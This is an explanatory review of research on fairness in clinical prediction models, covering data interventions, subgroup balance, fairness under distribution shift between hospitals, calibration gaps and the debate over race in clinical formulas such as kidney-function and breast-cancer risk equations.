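Hospitals that want more records of an underserved group usually have to get them from other hospitals, whose patients and practices differ. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) tested this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. They measured the change in accuracy for Black patients, White patients and a small group recorded as "Other". As a control, they added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital.

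The effect of adding data differed by group and by hospital. At one hospital, data from every other source improved accuracy overall and for both White and Black patients, but lowered it for the "Other" group. At another, adding data improved overall accuracy but sometimes made the model significantly worse for Black patients, even when the added patients came from the same hospital.

Common rules for choosing data did not help. Tan and colleagues found no significant link between a group's gain in accuracy and the rise in its share of the training data. Neither how many of the group's patients a source could supply nor how similar the source's patients were to the hospital's own predicted the gain.

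They found a better guide in what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who really have it. If the model predicts the outcome for 10% of a group and 25% have it, at least 15% of its predictions for that group must be wrong, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − discrepancy

Adding data sources that reduced a group's discrepancy tended to raise the group's accuracy. This is partly true by definition, because the discrepancy consists of wrong predictions. A hospital also can't easily use this relationship to choose sources in advance, since it has to train a model with each candidate source and test it on its own patients.

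Tan and colleagues then added recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's risk estimates to bring them closer to the observed rates. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, middle and worst choice of added hospital.

| Patients | Recalibrated? | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
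| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

They conclude that choosing the data well and recalibrating works best in general, and that the choice of data matters more. The table fully supports this only for White patients, who gained from recalibration whichever hospital supplied the data. For Black patients, the differences are within the margin of error. For the "Other" group, recalibrating after a bad choice of source increased the loss from 3.4 points to 13.

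A likely reason is that the team fitted the correction to 200 patients from all groups together, and at most of these hospitals the majority of those patients were White. That repeats the original problem, since a correction that suits the average patient may not suit a small group.

The figures for small groups are noisy. In Tan and colleagues' second experiment, on a Boston hospital's records, adding emergency patients to the training data for a model of urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points. The data contained only 17 Black patients with urgent admissions, so the loss amounts to less than one patient. The "best source" is also the one that performed best on the test patients, which a hospital could not have known beforehand. The finding that extra data can hurt a group seems solid, but these numbers are too unreliable to guide the choice of a data source.

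### When balancing the groups matters

Tan and colleagues made the training set larger, whereas Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept its size fixed and changed only its mix. They trained models on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits. For each way of splitting the data into two groups, such as men and women, they made 11 versions of the training set, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

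The effect of the training data's make-up depended heavily on how the data were divided into groups. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source. Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations of which groups benefit from a larger share of the training data: those that were scarce to begin with, those for whom the model did badly, or those in which the disease was unusually rare or common. None of these explanations predicted the results consistently.

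One proposed explanation is that the mix of groups in the training data matters when the model represents the two groups differently internally. For example, a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even doesn't need to know their colour, so one trained only on red digits also works on green ones. But it needs to recognise their shapes, so a model trained only on digits above five fails on those below.

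The measure of separation compares patients who have the same diagnosis but belong to different groups. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of internal patterns, between the two groups' chances of falling in the set. It runs from 0, when the groups look identical to the model, to 1, when they don't overlap. If the separation is at most ε, and two versions of a model differ only in a last layer trained on different mixes, then for any group a

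|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

where Acc is accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and the two versions differ by one point overall, no group's accuracy can differ between them by more than five points. When the groups look alike to the model, changing the mix can't achieve much. The formula doesn't say that a large separation guarantees a benefit, but in the experiments groups with more separation did respond more to the mix.

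Alloula and colleagues then applied this to two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. The angle of the X-ray and the type of procedure separated patients more than age, ethnicity and sex did. As predicted, balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by angle or procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups by two to three points.

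These effects are modest, and the study used coarse groups, such as White and non-White. It also warns against using the result as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups. A model that performs equally well with any mix of training data can still have a large gap between groups, and the result shows only that changing the mix of the same kind of data won't close it.

### Which gaps does scarcity explain?

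The skin-cancer gap is the failure best explained by a shortage of training images. Adding a few hundred photographs of biopsied lesions closed it, which training methods without new images had failed to do. Skin tone changes the photograph, much as the angle changes an X-ray, so a model probably needs examples of both light and dark skin. This is an inference, because Daneshjou and colleagues did not measure how far their models separate skin tones internally.

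The scarcity of women in the training data may explain part of the gap in predicting kidney injury at Michigan, but nobody yet knows what causes the gap at the veterans' hospitals. Scarcity can't explain why X-ray models miss more disease in women, who supply nearly half the images. The labels and the use of one decision threshold for groups with different disease prevalence are more likely causes. A care-management score trained on equal numbers of Black and White patients would still rank Black patients too low if it used cost as its label.

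Before paying for more data, a developer can test whether scarcity explains a model's higher error for an underserved group. Training the model several times while varying the group's share of the training data, as Alloula and colleagues did, shows whether the group's error is still falling as its share grows. This works only if the test set has enough cases from the group to show the difference. If the error is still falling, more records with reliable labels will probably help. If it has levelled off, the money is better spent on checking the labels.

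## Why can a model that is fair at one hospital be unfair at the next?

Developers usually check a model's fairness on patients from the hospital where they built it. A common standard is equalised odds, which requires the model to have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate (the share of healthy people it wrongly flags) in every group. The equalised-odds gap is the difference in these rates between groups. A gap close to zero at the first hospital can widen at the next, even with good labels and plenty of data from every group.

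### What can differ between two hospitals

The next hospital may serve different people. If a model moves from a city hospital to one in a town with many retirees, its patients will be older, a change researchers call a demographic shift. If nothing else differs, the model works as well as before for each age group, and only its overall results change.

The model's inputs may also differ between hospitals for patients of the same group with the same diagnosis, which is called covariate shift. The new hospital may have another brand of scanner, or its patients may see a doctor later, when a tumour has grown larger.

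In a label shift, patients of the same group have different recorded outcomes at the two hospitals. A disease may be more common at the new hospital, or its doctors may diagnose differently. For example, they may biopsy every suspicious mole, while dermatologists at the first hospital relied on photographs.

A compound shift combines several of these changes. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a new imaging device. Its images look different, and if the device reaches some groups of patients before others, it also changes who is in the data and how ill they are.

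### When does a small gap stay small?

A model's equalised-odds gap carries over to a new hospital if, among patients of the same group with the same outcome, the model's inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals. In symbols, with X for the inputs, S for the site, Y for the outcome and A for the group, the condition is

X ⊥ S | Y, A

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Once we know that a patient is a woman with pneumonia, her X-ray must give no further clue about which hospital took it.

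If the condition holds, the model turns the same mix of inputs into the same mix of scores at both hospitals. If the decision threshold is also unchanged, the model flags the same share of ill women at both hospitals, and the same share of healthy women. The same is true for men, so the gap between the sexes can't change, whether it is large or small.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that equalised odds still holds after any change in how common a disease is within each group, as long as the model's inputs keep the same distribution among that group's ill patients and among its healthy patients. Their example is a hospital that adjusts a model on 2019 data and finds by 2023 that the disease has become more common in one group.

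When an illness becomes more common in one group, a model can still meet equalised odds but fail other definitions of fairness. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, and 10% of each group is ill. It flags 170 of every 1,000 people in either group, and 47% of the people it flags are ill. At the next hospital, 20% of group B is ill, while the figure for group A is still 10%. The model still meets equalised odds, but it now flags 240 of every 1,000 people in group B, and 67% of them are ill. It is therefore unfair under a definition that requires equal flagging rates. Asiaee and Aryan prove that no useful model can keep flagging rates equal between the groups at both hospitals, except in special cases where the changes in prevalence match.

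A model that is fair at one hospital can be unfair at the next if the mix of early and advanced cases differs. Suppose the model catches 90% of advanced cases and 40% of early ones, and that 80% of cases in both groups are advanced. Its sensitivity is then 80% in each group. The next hospital runs a screening programme in group B's neighbourhoods, so only half of group B's cases there are advanced. Sensitivity in group B falls to 65%, which creates a 15-point gap even though the model and the prevalence of the disease are unchanged.

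The condition is most plausible when the disease produces the inputs, as when a tumour causes what appears on a scan. It is less plausible for an outcome that depends on how a hospital works, such as a long stay, because the same blood tests and treatments may lead to different outcomes at another hospital.

### A skin model moves from the US to Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. The model sorted cases into 26 common skin conditions and a category for everything else, and they counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among its top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other US cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

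To find out which parts of the data had shifted, the team drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In this graph, age and sex influence which skin conditions people get, and all three influence the photographs. The team then tested whether the site directly affected each variable.

The Colombian patients were older, so some conditions would be more common among them even if the rates at each age were the same at both sites. The test therefore weights the patients so that both sites have the same mix of ages and sexes, then compares how common each condition is. When it compares the photographs, it also balances the conditions. It repeats each comparison on many random samples to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

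The method did well in tests where the team already knew the answer. It raised a false alarm about 5% of the time when they compared random parts of the same collection, as intended. When they deliberately changed the number of young patients with one condition, it detected the change.

Every part of the data differed between the US and Colombia. The median age was 44 in Colombia and 40 in the US. Three of the 27 categories differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex. The photographs also differed among patients with the same age, sex and condition, possibly because the number per case differed. Among women over 65 with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US, although there were only 18 such cases in Colombia. With this many changes, the data met none of the known conditions under which fairness carries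 over.

The test is better at finding shifts than at ruling them out. A non-significant difference may only mean that there were too few patients, and the test can't examine anything the records omit. Its results also depend on the causal graph, which the researchers drew from their own assumptions and describe as illustrative.

### When a fairness correction backfires

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether a fairness correction would still work when a model was used in a new setting. They built a model on data from the general medical, surgical and trauma intensive-care units of one Boston hospital. It used the first 24 hours of records to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. They then applied it to 10,442 patients in the same hospital's two heart units, so the test covered only a move between kinds of ward.

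Before any correction, accuracy differed by about seven points between the best-served and worst-served age groups in both the general units and the heart units, but the groups were different in each. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was comparatively low in the general units and comparatively high in the heart units.

The team adjusted the model's predictions until error rates in the general units were nearly equal across age groups. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, however, the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points, and the equalised-odds gap rose from 5 points to 16. A hospital that checked the correction only in its general units would have missed these increases.

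The correction probably backfired because it compensated for errors that the model made only in the general units. If a model underestimates risk for one age group, a correction can raise that group's predictions. Where the model did not underestimate the group's risk, the same increase makes its predictions too high.

The causal test again showed a compound shift. Heart patients were older than patients in the general units, and 65% of them were men, compared with 50% in the general units. They also had different illnesses and treatments from general patients of the same age and sex. These differences probably come from the reason for admission, which the model did not have. One proposed safeguard is to use only inputs that meet the condition for fairness to carry over, but here no input met it.

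### How much do racial gaps vary between hospitals?

The largest comparison of this kind, *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used records from 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 hospitals across the US in 2014 and 2015. At each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, the researchers trained a model to predict death in hospital, then tested it at the other nine. The AUC was usually between 0.78 and 0.83.

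The fairness measure was the difference between the false-negative rate among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, and the rate among everyone else. The typical difference was 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from about 5 to 17 points. Some models missed more deaths in the minority group, and others in the majority. Neither AUC nor calibration at a hospital predicted the size of the racial gap there.

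Chance probably accounts for part of this spread. Each test used about 1,600 patients. If 5% died and a fifth of those deaths were in the minority group, that group's false-negative rate would be based on about 16 deaths, and one more missed death would raise it by six points. The researchers averaged their results over 100 random samples, but the samples came from the same patients, so averaging removes only some of the noise.

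When the hospitals were pooled into four US regions, with 5,000 patients from each, the loss of AUC between regions almost disappeared and the typical racial difference fell to 4 points. The more varied training data may explain the improvement, but larger samples would also have produced smaller differences.

The study used an algorithm that infers a causal graph from the data to look for the source of the differences. Race had a direct link to nine of the 14 inputs, such as blood pressure, and four of these also varied directly between hospitals. A model trained at one hospital may therefore learn a relationship between these inputs and death that doesn't hold for the same racial group elsewhere. Race in this graph can stand for many factors missing from the records, including differences in the care patients received.

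### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without a clinical basis. Enlarged hearts are more common in older people, so a model can gain accuracy by recognising signs of age in an X-ray and giving anyone who has them a higher estimated risk. It will then miss more enlarged hearts in young people. A different X-ray machine at the next hospital can change which patients the model detects signs of age in, and so whose enlarged hearts it misses.

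Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Each model learned to recognise one of four findings: no disease, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung. For each finding, the team grouped patients in four ways: by age, sex, race, or sex and race together. For each grouping, they tried six training methods with 12 settings each, and ran each setting three times.

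The team trained the same kind of simple classifier as in the CheXzero study and used its AUC to measure how much demographic information each model's internal features contained.

Models with more of this information also had larger fairness gaps, measured as the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for the gap between young and old patients in models trained to recognise X-rays without disease, and 0.59 for the gap between men and women in models trained to recognise collapsed lungs. As in the CheXzero study, these correlations don't prove that the models used the information.

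Several training methods narrowed the gaps in Boston. Some give more weight to groups the model does badly on. Others train a second network to guess the patient's group from the model's features and penalise the model when the guess is right, so the features gradually lose that information. With standard training, the share of enlarged hearts the model missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. These methods could close that gap while keeping a similar AUC.

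Among the models that recognised X-rays without disease, those with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Some conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group. In the earlier example, the model had equal error rates in both groups at the second hospital, but flagged patients there had a 47% chance of being ill in group A and a 67% chance in group B.

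### Accuracy carried over, but fairness often did not

The team then ran the Boston models on five other collections, from Stanford, the Washington area, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, models with smaller age gaps in Boston also tended to have smaller ones elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs in groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, meaning that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere.

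In five of the 16 pairs of task and patient grouping, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak. Only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, recorded race, so the eight pairs involving race compare Boston with just one other American hospital system.

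One of the team's models was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without disease, and there it wrongly cleared ill men and ill women almost equally often. In Boston, the share of ill women it wrongly cleared rose by 3.9 percentage points and the share of ill men by 0.8, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A correction made at Stanford could not have targeted this gap, because the gap had not yet appeared.

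### Choosing a model before it leaves home

A developer with no data from the next hospital must still choose which version of the model to send there. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice using only data from the original site. They considered only models with an AUC close to that of the best standard model. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen model's fairness gap at the new site exceeded that of the fairest available model.

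On average, over 42 combinations of outside collection, task and patient grouping, choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap at home. Of the six training methods, the one that penalises demographic information also led to the smallest gaps.

The rule is useful because developers can apply it without outside data. But it describes averages, so it can't predict how large the gap will be at a particular hospital. The 42 combinations also come from the same five collections, so they are not independent confirmations of the rule.

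### Should developers remove demographic information altogether?

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that training a model until its features contain no demographic information can't improve its predictions for patients like those in its training data. Removing the information makes a difference only if the model would otherwise have used it, and an ideal model uses it only if it helps to predict the label. For patients like those in the training data, a model that loses this help predicts worse. Removal can improve predictions only when the link between group and label is weaker or absent where clinicians use the model.

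The team then did 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They damaged one group's training data by removing some of its records, changing its labels or altering its images, then tested the models on undamaged data. Removing demographic information helped that group only when its images had been altered and the groups were easy to tell apart in the images. When the groups were hard to tell apart, removing it made the model less accurate for both, probably because the signs of disease and of group membership were hard to separate.

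Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that a model whose features have the same distribution in both groups must flag the same share of each, even if illness is more common in one. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B are ill, and the model flags 20% of both. It must wrongly flag at least 10% of group A and miss illness in at least 10% of group B. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

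A weaker requirement avoids this problem. The features need to look alike only among patients with the same outcome, so that ill men resemble ill women and healthy men resemble healthy women. Parikh and colleagues tested both requirements on Stanford chest X-rays after removing half of the women with the disease from the data, which made the disease rarer in women. The table's calibration gap is the difference between men and women in how far the average predicted risk is from the observed rate. Both gaps are in percentage points.

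| Finding | Features must look alike | AUC | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs | No requirement | 0.84 | 10 | 1 |
| Fluid in the lungs | In men and women overall | 0.83 | 5 | 10 |
| Fluid in the lungs | In men and women with the same outcome | 0.83 | 2 | 7 |
| Enlarged heart | No requirement | 0.85 | 9 | 1 |
| Enlarged heart | In men and women overall | 0.84 | 5 | 7 |
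| Enlarged heart | In men and women with the same outcome | 0.84 | 1 | 5 |

On X-rays, both requirements narrowed the equalised-odds gap with almost no loss of AUC, but both made calibration much worse. On a non-medical Dutch dataset, making the groups look alike overall raised the equalised-odds gap from 5 points to 31. The weaker requirement caused no such increase. It also held up when the researchers changed the prevalence in one group after training, as the theory predicts.

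No method removed all the demographic information. On the X-rays, a classifier could still identify a patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.6, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits because their methods removed only the excess demographic information. That would fit the results of Yang and colleagues, whose rule chose the model with the least demographic information among those that still predicted disease well.

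Some demographic information is clinically useful. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a model that could not tell men from women would be worse at finding it. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proposes that an expert use the causal graph to decide which links between demographic group and disease a model may fairly use. The fairest model is then the one that predicts best on data without the unfair links. This makes the ethical choice explicit, but such data may not exist, so it may be impossible to test whether a model meets the definition.

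### Recent attempts at fairness that survives a move

One approach is to train a model to attend to the areas of an image that radiologists have marked as showing disease. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with chest X-ray models in *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs* and tested them on outside collections. The gaps in sensitivity between the sexes and between age groups narrowed in all six comparisons. For fluid around the lungs, the age gap fell from 17.4 points to 11.3.

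Other measures were less consistent. The paper counts improvements in 27 of 30 comparisons, but six of the 30 measure how closely the model's attention matched the radiologists', not fairness. In the other 24, the gap narrowed 18 times and widened six times. Directing the model's attention to random areas also narrowed the gaps between the sexes, but it made the model worse. A smaller gap can therefore come from a loss of accuracy, so a hospital needs to see each group's results as well as the difference between them.

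Another approach is to add artificial images. In *CIPHER*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an image generator that can produce new X-rays or edit real ones, for instance to make a patient look older while leaving the disease unchanged. They trained a diagnostic model on equal numbers of real and artificial images from Stanford and tested it on X-rays from Boston. Compared with a model trained with artificial images that varied only the disease, the largest difference in AUC was 0.038 (36%) smaller between age groups and 0.028 (44%) smaller between racial groups. Overall AUC barely changed. Gaps of about 0.07 for age and 0.04 for race remained, and because AUC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, these results don't show whether the difference in missed disease also shrank.

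*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes a model trained first on artificial X-rays and then on real ones. Its AUC rose for all eight groups defined by age and sex in each of four datasets, but at the home site the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups hardly changed.

Retraining at the new site is the most direct remedy, but it doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examines a model for predicting prolonged opioid use that researchers brought to the US veterans' health system. Retraining it there raised the AUC, but the model's benefit remained uneven, with disparities for Hispanic patients, patients who had already taken opioids and those with other severe illnesses.

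Asiaee and Aryan offer a method for hospitals that have no diagnoses to retrain on. If only prevalence has changed, a hospital can estimate the new prevalence in each group from the model's inputs and reset the decision thresholds to equalise flagging rates. They tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data. It assumes that ill patients look the same at both sites, and that healthy patients do too. The shifts that Schrouff and colleagues found in Colombia and in the heart units did not meet this assumption.

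All of these results come from stored records or images, and none shows what happened to patients. The X-ray studies also rely heavily on the same public collections. Yang and colleagues trained most of their models on Boston images and used Stanford's for part of the outside test, while Jia and colleagues did the reverse. A method that narrows gaps when a model moves between these two American academic centres may not do so in a rural clinic or another country. The labels in both collections depend on the wording of radiologists' reports, so if radiologists at the two sites describe the same X-ray differently, part of the apparent change in the model's fairness comes from the labels.

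## How do calibration gaps lead to missed care?

A patient can miss treatment when a model's estimate is too low and falls below the decision threshold, even if the model ranks everyone correctly. The care-management score led to missed care in this way because it predicted cost well but need badly. A model with a sound label can also lead to missed care if its estimates are right on average but too low for one group.

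### Reading a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst sorts patients by predicted risk and splits them into, say, ten bands of equal size. The analyst then plots each band's average prediction against the share of its patients who had the outcome. In a well-calibrated model, the points lie along the diagonal. Calibration within groups means that the points lie along the diagonal for each group separately, such as men and women, or Black and White patients.

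A line fitted through the points of a calibration curve has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 if the model is perfectly calibrated. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is above 0, real risks are higher than predicted across the whole range. A slope above 1 usually means that the predictions are too close together. *Prognostic models for mortality and hospitalisation risk*, a 2026 study of Australians with chronic lung disease, found slopes above 1 in all its models, with patients at even lower risk than predicted when predictions were low and at even higher risk when predictions were high. Some analysts fit the line to the risks and others to the logarithm of the odds, so slopes from different studies are not always comparable.

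These errors don't affect the AUC, which depends only on ranking. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes an extreme case, a model that predicts damage to the heart's arteries in Kawasaki disease. Its developers had overrepresented the rare cases in training, and its estimates were about 18 times too high. Changing only the intercept brought the predicted total into line with the observed total. The slope stayed at 0.94, and the ranking of patients did not change.

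### The patient at 8%

Suppose developers train a model on a population in which 10% of patients have a disease, and doctors treat patients whose estimated risk is 10% or higher. A clinic then uses the model for a group in which 20% have the disease. The model estimates the risk of one woman in this group at 8%, so her doctor doesn't treat her.

If the disease presents in the same way in both populations, her real risk follows from the two prevalences. The odds of a disease are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it. With π₁ for the prevalence in the training data and π₂ for the prevalence in her group,

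true odds = model odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

The prevalence odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in her group and 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 in the training data, a ratio of 2.25. The model's 8% estimate gives her odds of 0.08/0.92 = 0.087, and multiplying by 2.25 corrects them to 0.196. Her corrected risk is 0.196/1.196, or about 16%, well above the 10% treatment threshold. A true risk of 10% corresponds to an estimate of about 4.7% in her group, so everyone in the group with an estimate between 4.7% and 10% also misses treatment.

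The formula assumes that ill patients have the same mix of model inputs in both populations, and that healthy patients do too. It fails if the new group's cases are mostly early ones with fainter signs. It also fails if the model already uses the factor that makes the disease more common. For example, if the group's prevalence is higher only because its members are older, and the model includes age, then the original 8% estimate may be right and the correction would count age twice.

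A wrong prevalence figure also does damage. If doctors have found only half of the group's cases, the records show a prevalence of 10% instead of the true 20%, so the multiplier is 1 and the woman's estimated risk stays at 8%.

### How many patients end up on the wrong side?

The clearest recent count of missed care comes from breast cancer screening. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used data from 931,186 women to compare a model that includes race and ethnicity with a version that does not. The model estimates a woman's risk of an advanced breast cancer within six years, which doctors can use to decide how often to screen her and whether to add other imaging.

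Among women screened every year, the model without race predicted 61 advanced cancers for every 100 that occurred in Black women, and 128 for every 100 in Asian women. The model with race had placed 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer in the intermediate-risk or high-risk categories, compared with 47.5% for the model without it. The data contained 192 advanced cancers in Black women, so the model without race placed roughly 53 fewer of these women in those categories.

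Removing race barely changed the AUC, which fell from 0.682 to 0.677 overall and rose from 0.653 to 0.656 among Black women. A developer who compared the two versions by AUC within each group would have had no reason to prefer the one that found more of Black women's cancers.

The version with race also flagged many more Black women who stayed well. It put 58.5% of all Black women in the higher categories, compared with 24.1% for the version without race, and some of them would have had unnecessary scans and biopsies. Its predictions matched the observed rate exactly in every racial group, but a regression with a term for each group does this almost automatically on its own training data, so the match doesn't show how well the model would do on other data.

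The evidence on heart disease conflicts. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which estimate ten-year risk without using race, and US blood pressure guidelines now use them to determine who gets treatment. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) reports a test on 2.5 million veterans, in which the calibration slope was 1.09 overall and 1.29 among Black veterans. In these studies, a slope above 1 means risk is higher than predicted. If the calibration line passes close to zero, a Black veteran with an estimate between 5.8% and 7.5% has a real risk above 7.5%.

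Other tests found less of a problem. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT with older equations on 298,276 patients. PREVENT was close to correct in every racial and ethnic group, while the older equations, which unlike PREVENT use race, overestimated risk in all of them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, also judged PREVENT fair across demographic and social groups. But the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) summarises a study of 270,320 patients in four health systems in which calibration varied widely between systems and social groups.

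Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers estimate the observed rate of heart attacks. Several studies used a method that, in effect, treats people who died of other causes as if they could still have a heart attack. This inflates the rate, most of all in groups with many other deaths, such as poorer patients. Harris and colleagues point out that a study at Duke University used this method and found large underestimates of risk for Black patients, Medicaid patients and people in deprived areas. The method may account for part of that gap.

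Calibration gaps by income can also be small. *Deriving the anticholinergic medication index for delirium and falls in older people* tested a model that predicts hospital admissions for falls or delirium. There were 7% more cases than predicted overall, and the gap was slightly larger in the most deprived fifth of areas.

### Should race be in the formula?

People who want race out of clinical formulas argue that race is a social category, and that a race term applies a group's average to an individual. The average may itself result from worse care, but the formula uses it as a fact about the patient.

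Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and the standard 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Patients in the United States can start collecting waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. If the result was 18 before the multiplier, a White patient qualified, but a Black patient with the same blood test got an estimate of 20.9 and had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

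Those who want to keep race in prediction models point to what happens without it. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used data from 4,230 patients in Southern California to build models that predict whether bowel cancer will return after surgery. Such predictions help doctors decide how closely to follow a patient. Without race, the calibration slope was 1.00 overall but 1.51 for Black patients, so the model underestimated risk for the Black patients most likely to relapse. With race, the slope for Black patients was 1.09. The table shows the error rates at a threshold of 5%.

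| Patients | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Applying these rates to the number of recurrences in each group gives about 34 missed recurrences with either model. Adding race raised the number missed among White patients from about 7 to 17 and lowered it among everyone else from about 27 to 18. The counts are small, and the result depends on the threshold.

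Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs recurrences found against unnecessary follow-up. Net benefit was slightly higher for Black and White patients when the model left out race, and slightly higher for Hispanic and Asian patients when the model included it. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have had a higher net benefit than using any of the models.

Adding race to a model can also cause harm. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two models on emergency visits to a Boston hospital, one with race and one without. The AUC was 0.839 with race and 0.838 without. But adding race lowered the share of admitted patients whom the model flagged from 53.5% to 43.2% among Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% among Hispanic patients. In the test data, the model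 with race missed about 730 more Black patients and 240 more Hispanic patients, although its calibration looked good.

The two results are compatible because their labels record different things. Advanced breast cancer is a disease, and a screening programme needs to account for its higher rate in Black women, whatever the cause. Hospital admission is a doctor's decision, and this hospital admitted 43.4% of White patients and 28.6% of Black patients. Some of that difference must reflect age and illness, but if some of it reflects unequal treatment, a model that uses race will learn to repeat it and still be well calibrated. Race is therefore much harder to defend as an input when the label records what clinicians did.

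Researchers can also take a middle course and replace race with whatever it stands for. Khor and colleagues cite work on kidney function and urinary infections in which other variables replaced race without a loss of accuracy for any group. This isn't always possible. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* gives the example of family history of bowel cancer, which may be less well recorded for Black patients. A formula that ignores race has to give "no family history" the same weight for everyone, even if it is less informative for some patients.

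### What happened when race came out

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, reports that more and more specialties and hospitals are giving up tools that adjust for race. Kidney care has gone furthest. The journalist Durham (2025) reports that in July 2022 the organisation that manages the US transplant system barred hospitals from using the race-based equation, and in January 2023 it told them to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the equation had delayed. A version of a childbirth calculator without race has existed since 2021. Durham also reports that many doctors and hospital systems are fighting to keep race adjustments.

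The effects on care are real but uneven. At one transplant centre, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible to have their waiting time corrected. Of these, 109 were credited with an average of 2.7 more years. Another 104 got nothing because the centre could not find the old laboratory results it needed, and nine had died. The correction probably favoured patients who had seen a kidney doctor early, since they were the ones with old results. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list after twelve Philadelphia-area health systems dropped race from four algorithms, including the kidney function equation.

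Neither count has a comparison group or measures how many patients lived longer. The race-free kidney equation also loses some accuracy. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which leaving out race made estimates of kidney function too low for Black patients. That error leads to earlier specialist care, while the error from leaving race out of the breast cancer model delays it. The effect of removing race on a group depends on whether the race term raised or lowered that group's estimates, so a single policy for all formulas will help in some cases and hurt in others.

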